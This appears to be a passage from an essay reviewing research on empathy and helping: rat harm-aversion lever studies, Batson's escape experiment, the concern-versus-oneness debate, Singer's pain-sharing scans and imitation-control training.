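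The rats still avoided the harmful lever when it gave two pellets and the harmless lever gave one, but not when the harmful lever gave three. The average rat would therefore give up at most roughly one to two extra pellets to spare its neighbour. *Exploring rodent prosociality*, a 2025 review, describes a later version by Hess and colleagues in which the harmless lever gave no food and females delivered more shocks than males. The review calls the method promising but still new.

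Since the drug reduced both freezing and harm aversion, shared pain may well help change how a rat behaves. This link is not yet firm, because silencing a whole region affects more than its mirror neurons. The same region is also involved when the other animal's experience is pleasant. Basile, Schafroth and colleagues (2020) found in *The anterior cingulate cortex is necessary for forming prosocial preferences* that monkeys with damage to this region could not learn new preferences for images that brought another monkey a reward.

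But the lever test does not show whether a rat cares about its neighbour or just dislikes hearing squeaks. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues describe harm to others as a "negative reinforcer", something unpleasant that an animal learns to avoid. To find out whether the rat acts for its neighbour's sake, they would need to give it an easy way to stop hearing the squeaks without sparing the neighbour.

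### Why shared distress can lead to withdrawal

Emotional contagion makes the observer of someone's suffering feel bad, but she can feel better by leaving as well as by helping. Suppose that watching the suffering is as bad for her as losing 6 points, and that she loses 4 points by helping and 1 by leaving. If she only wants relief, she will leave. If the suffering is just as bad for her when she can't see it, she loses 1 + 6 = 7 points by leaving and only 4 by helping, so she will help.

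Daniel Batson and colleagues tested this in 1981. Forty-four women watched a student called Elaine appear to receive painful shocks, and could offer to take her place. Half knew they could leave after the second of her ten trials, and the others expected to watch all ten. To vary how much concern participants felt for Elaine, the team told some that her interests and values were like their own, and others that they were different. The table shows how many offered to take her place.

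| | Could leave early | Had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Elaine seemed different | 18% | 64% |
| Elaine seemed similar | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different, most women helped only if they would otherwise have had to keep watching. When she seemed similar, an easy exit did not reduce helping in this way. Each group had only eleven women, but the gap between 18% and 91% is very large. Batson took the results to mean that concern makes people want to benefit the other person, whereas personal distress makes them want to escape their own distress.

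Strong distress can also prevent helping. A rat that freezes in distress does not press levers, and an overwhelmed toddler seeks comfort for herself. Paulus says in Patsnap's *Concern for others emerges during second year of life* that to feel concern, "you also have to be able to regulate the emotion". *The emergence of human prosociality*, a 2014 review, adds that even a person who knows exactly how another feels may not care. It says empathy turns into concern when the observer also values the other person. In a program, an affective coupling plays much the same role as valuing the other person.

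### Concern or a feeling of oneness?

A weakness of Batson's experiment is that telling a woman that Elaine resembles her may not only increase her concern but also make her see something of herself in Elaine. In 1997 Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued that this feeling of oneness, a form of self-other overlap, leads people to help, rather than concern. If people see part of themselves in the person they help, they are also helping themselves, so their motive is not purely altruistic.

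In one study, people imagined a near-stranger, an acquaintance, a good friend or a close relative in trouble, and said how much they would do to help. They also rated their concern for that person and their sense of oneness with them, partly by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees. Concern predicted helping on its own, but not after controlling for oneness.

Batson and colleagues replied in the same year with experiments that varied both concern and whether the person in need belonged to the participant's own group. Participants who felt more concern still helped more, and merging between self and other, as the researchers measured it, did not explain why.

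Cialdini's design probably favoured oneness as the explanation for helping. People feel closer to relatives than to strangers, but they also have duties to relatives and expect to need their help one day. A measure of closeness would capture all of this, unlike a rating of concern. Participants also only imagined helping, so they didn't have to give anything up. Batson's exit test can't separate oneness from concern, because someone who feels another's suffering as partly her own may not be able to leave it behind either. The coupled drive in the simulations is ambiguous in the same way, since one can read the partner's share of it as concern for the partner or as an extension of the self.

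Oneness is different from the self-other indistinction in Nagai's account. A woman who feels at one with her sick sister still knows which of them is ill, and gives her sister the medicine instead of taking it herself. If Cialdini is right, a feeling of overlap may motivate help in people who can already tell themselves from others, but that isn't evidence that an infant's failure to tell itself from others would also motivate help.

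### Sharing less pain with people who cheat

In 2006 Tania Singer and colleagues found that how much people share another person's pain depends on how that person has behaved. If sharing came first and caring followed from it, one might expect people to share everyone's pain about equally. In the study, thirty-two people played a money game with two actors, one who played fairly and one who didn't. The participants then lay in a brain scanner while the actors received painful stimulation to the hand.

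When the fair player was in pain, both men and women showed activity in pain-related areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex. When the unfair player was in pain, this activity was slightly weaker in women and much weaker in men. In the men, an area associated with reward was more active, especially in those who said they wanted revenge. The men could see both players' pain, but some apparently liked seeing the unfair player's, as a possessor with a negative coupling weight would.

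The study did not measure helping. In 2010, Grit Hein, Singer and others, including Batson, measured it by letting football fans take on part of another fan's pain. Activity in the insula, one of the pain-related areas, predicted who would help a supporter of their own team. When the other fan supported a rival team, activity in the reward area was the better predictor, and it predicted refusal. Sharing another person's pain can therefore accompany helping even when the helper has to suffer, but an existing attitude to that person influences how much pain people share. Neither experiment shows that sharing pain creates the attitude.

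### Training people not to imitate

Researchers can't easily assign people an attitude at random, but they can train people to control imitation. In 2012 Idalmis Santiesteban, Cecilia Heyes and colleagues trained one group of adults to copy the finger movements they saw. A second group practised not imitating, by moving a different finger from the one they saw move, and a third practised a task that required self-control but didn't involve imitation. A day later, the second group was best at taking another person's visual perspective.

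In 2016, Marie de Guzman and colleagues found that people trained to control imitation showed stronger responses in their motor system to another's pain and, in a second experiment, reported more empathy. This is the reverse of what would be expected if empathy depended on treating another's movement as one's own, because practice in imitating should then increase empathy and practice in not imitating should reduce it. The finding fits the view that empathy requires observers to distinguish their own state from the other person's.

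But the training may not have removed the shared representation. To move the index finger when someone else moved the little finger, participants had to notice the other person's movement and hold back their own matching response, so they may have become better at representing both their own movements and the other person's. The finding counts against the idea that less separation between self and other always means more empathy. Neither study tested whether the trained participants would do more to help someone in need.
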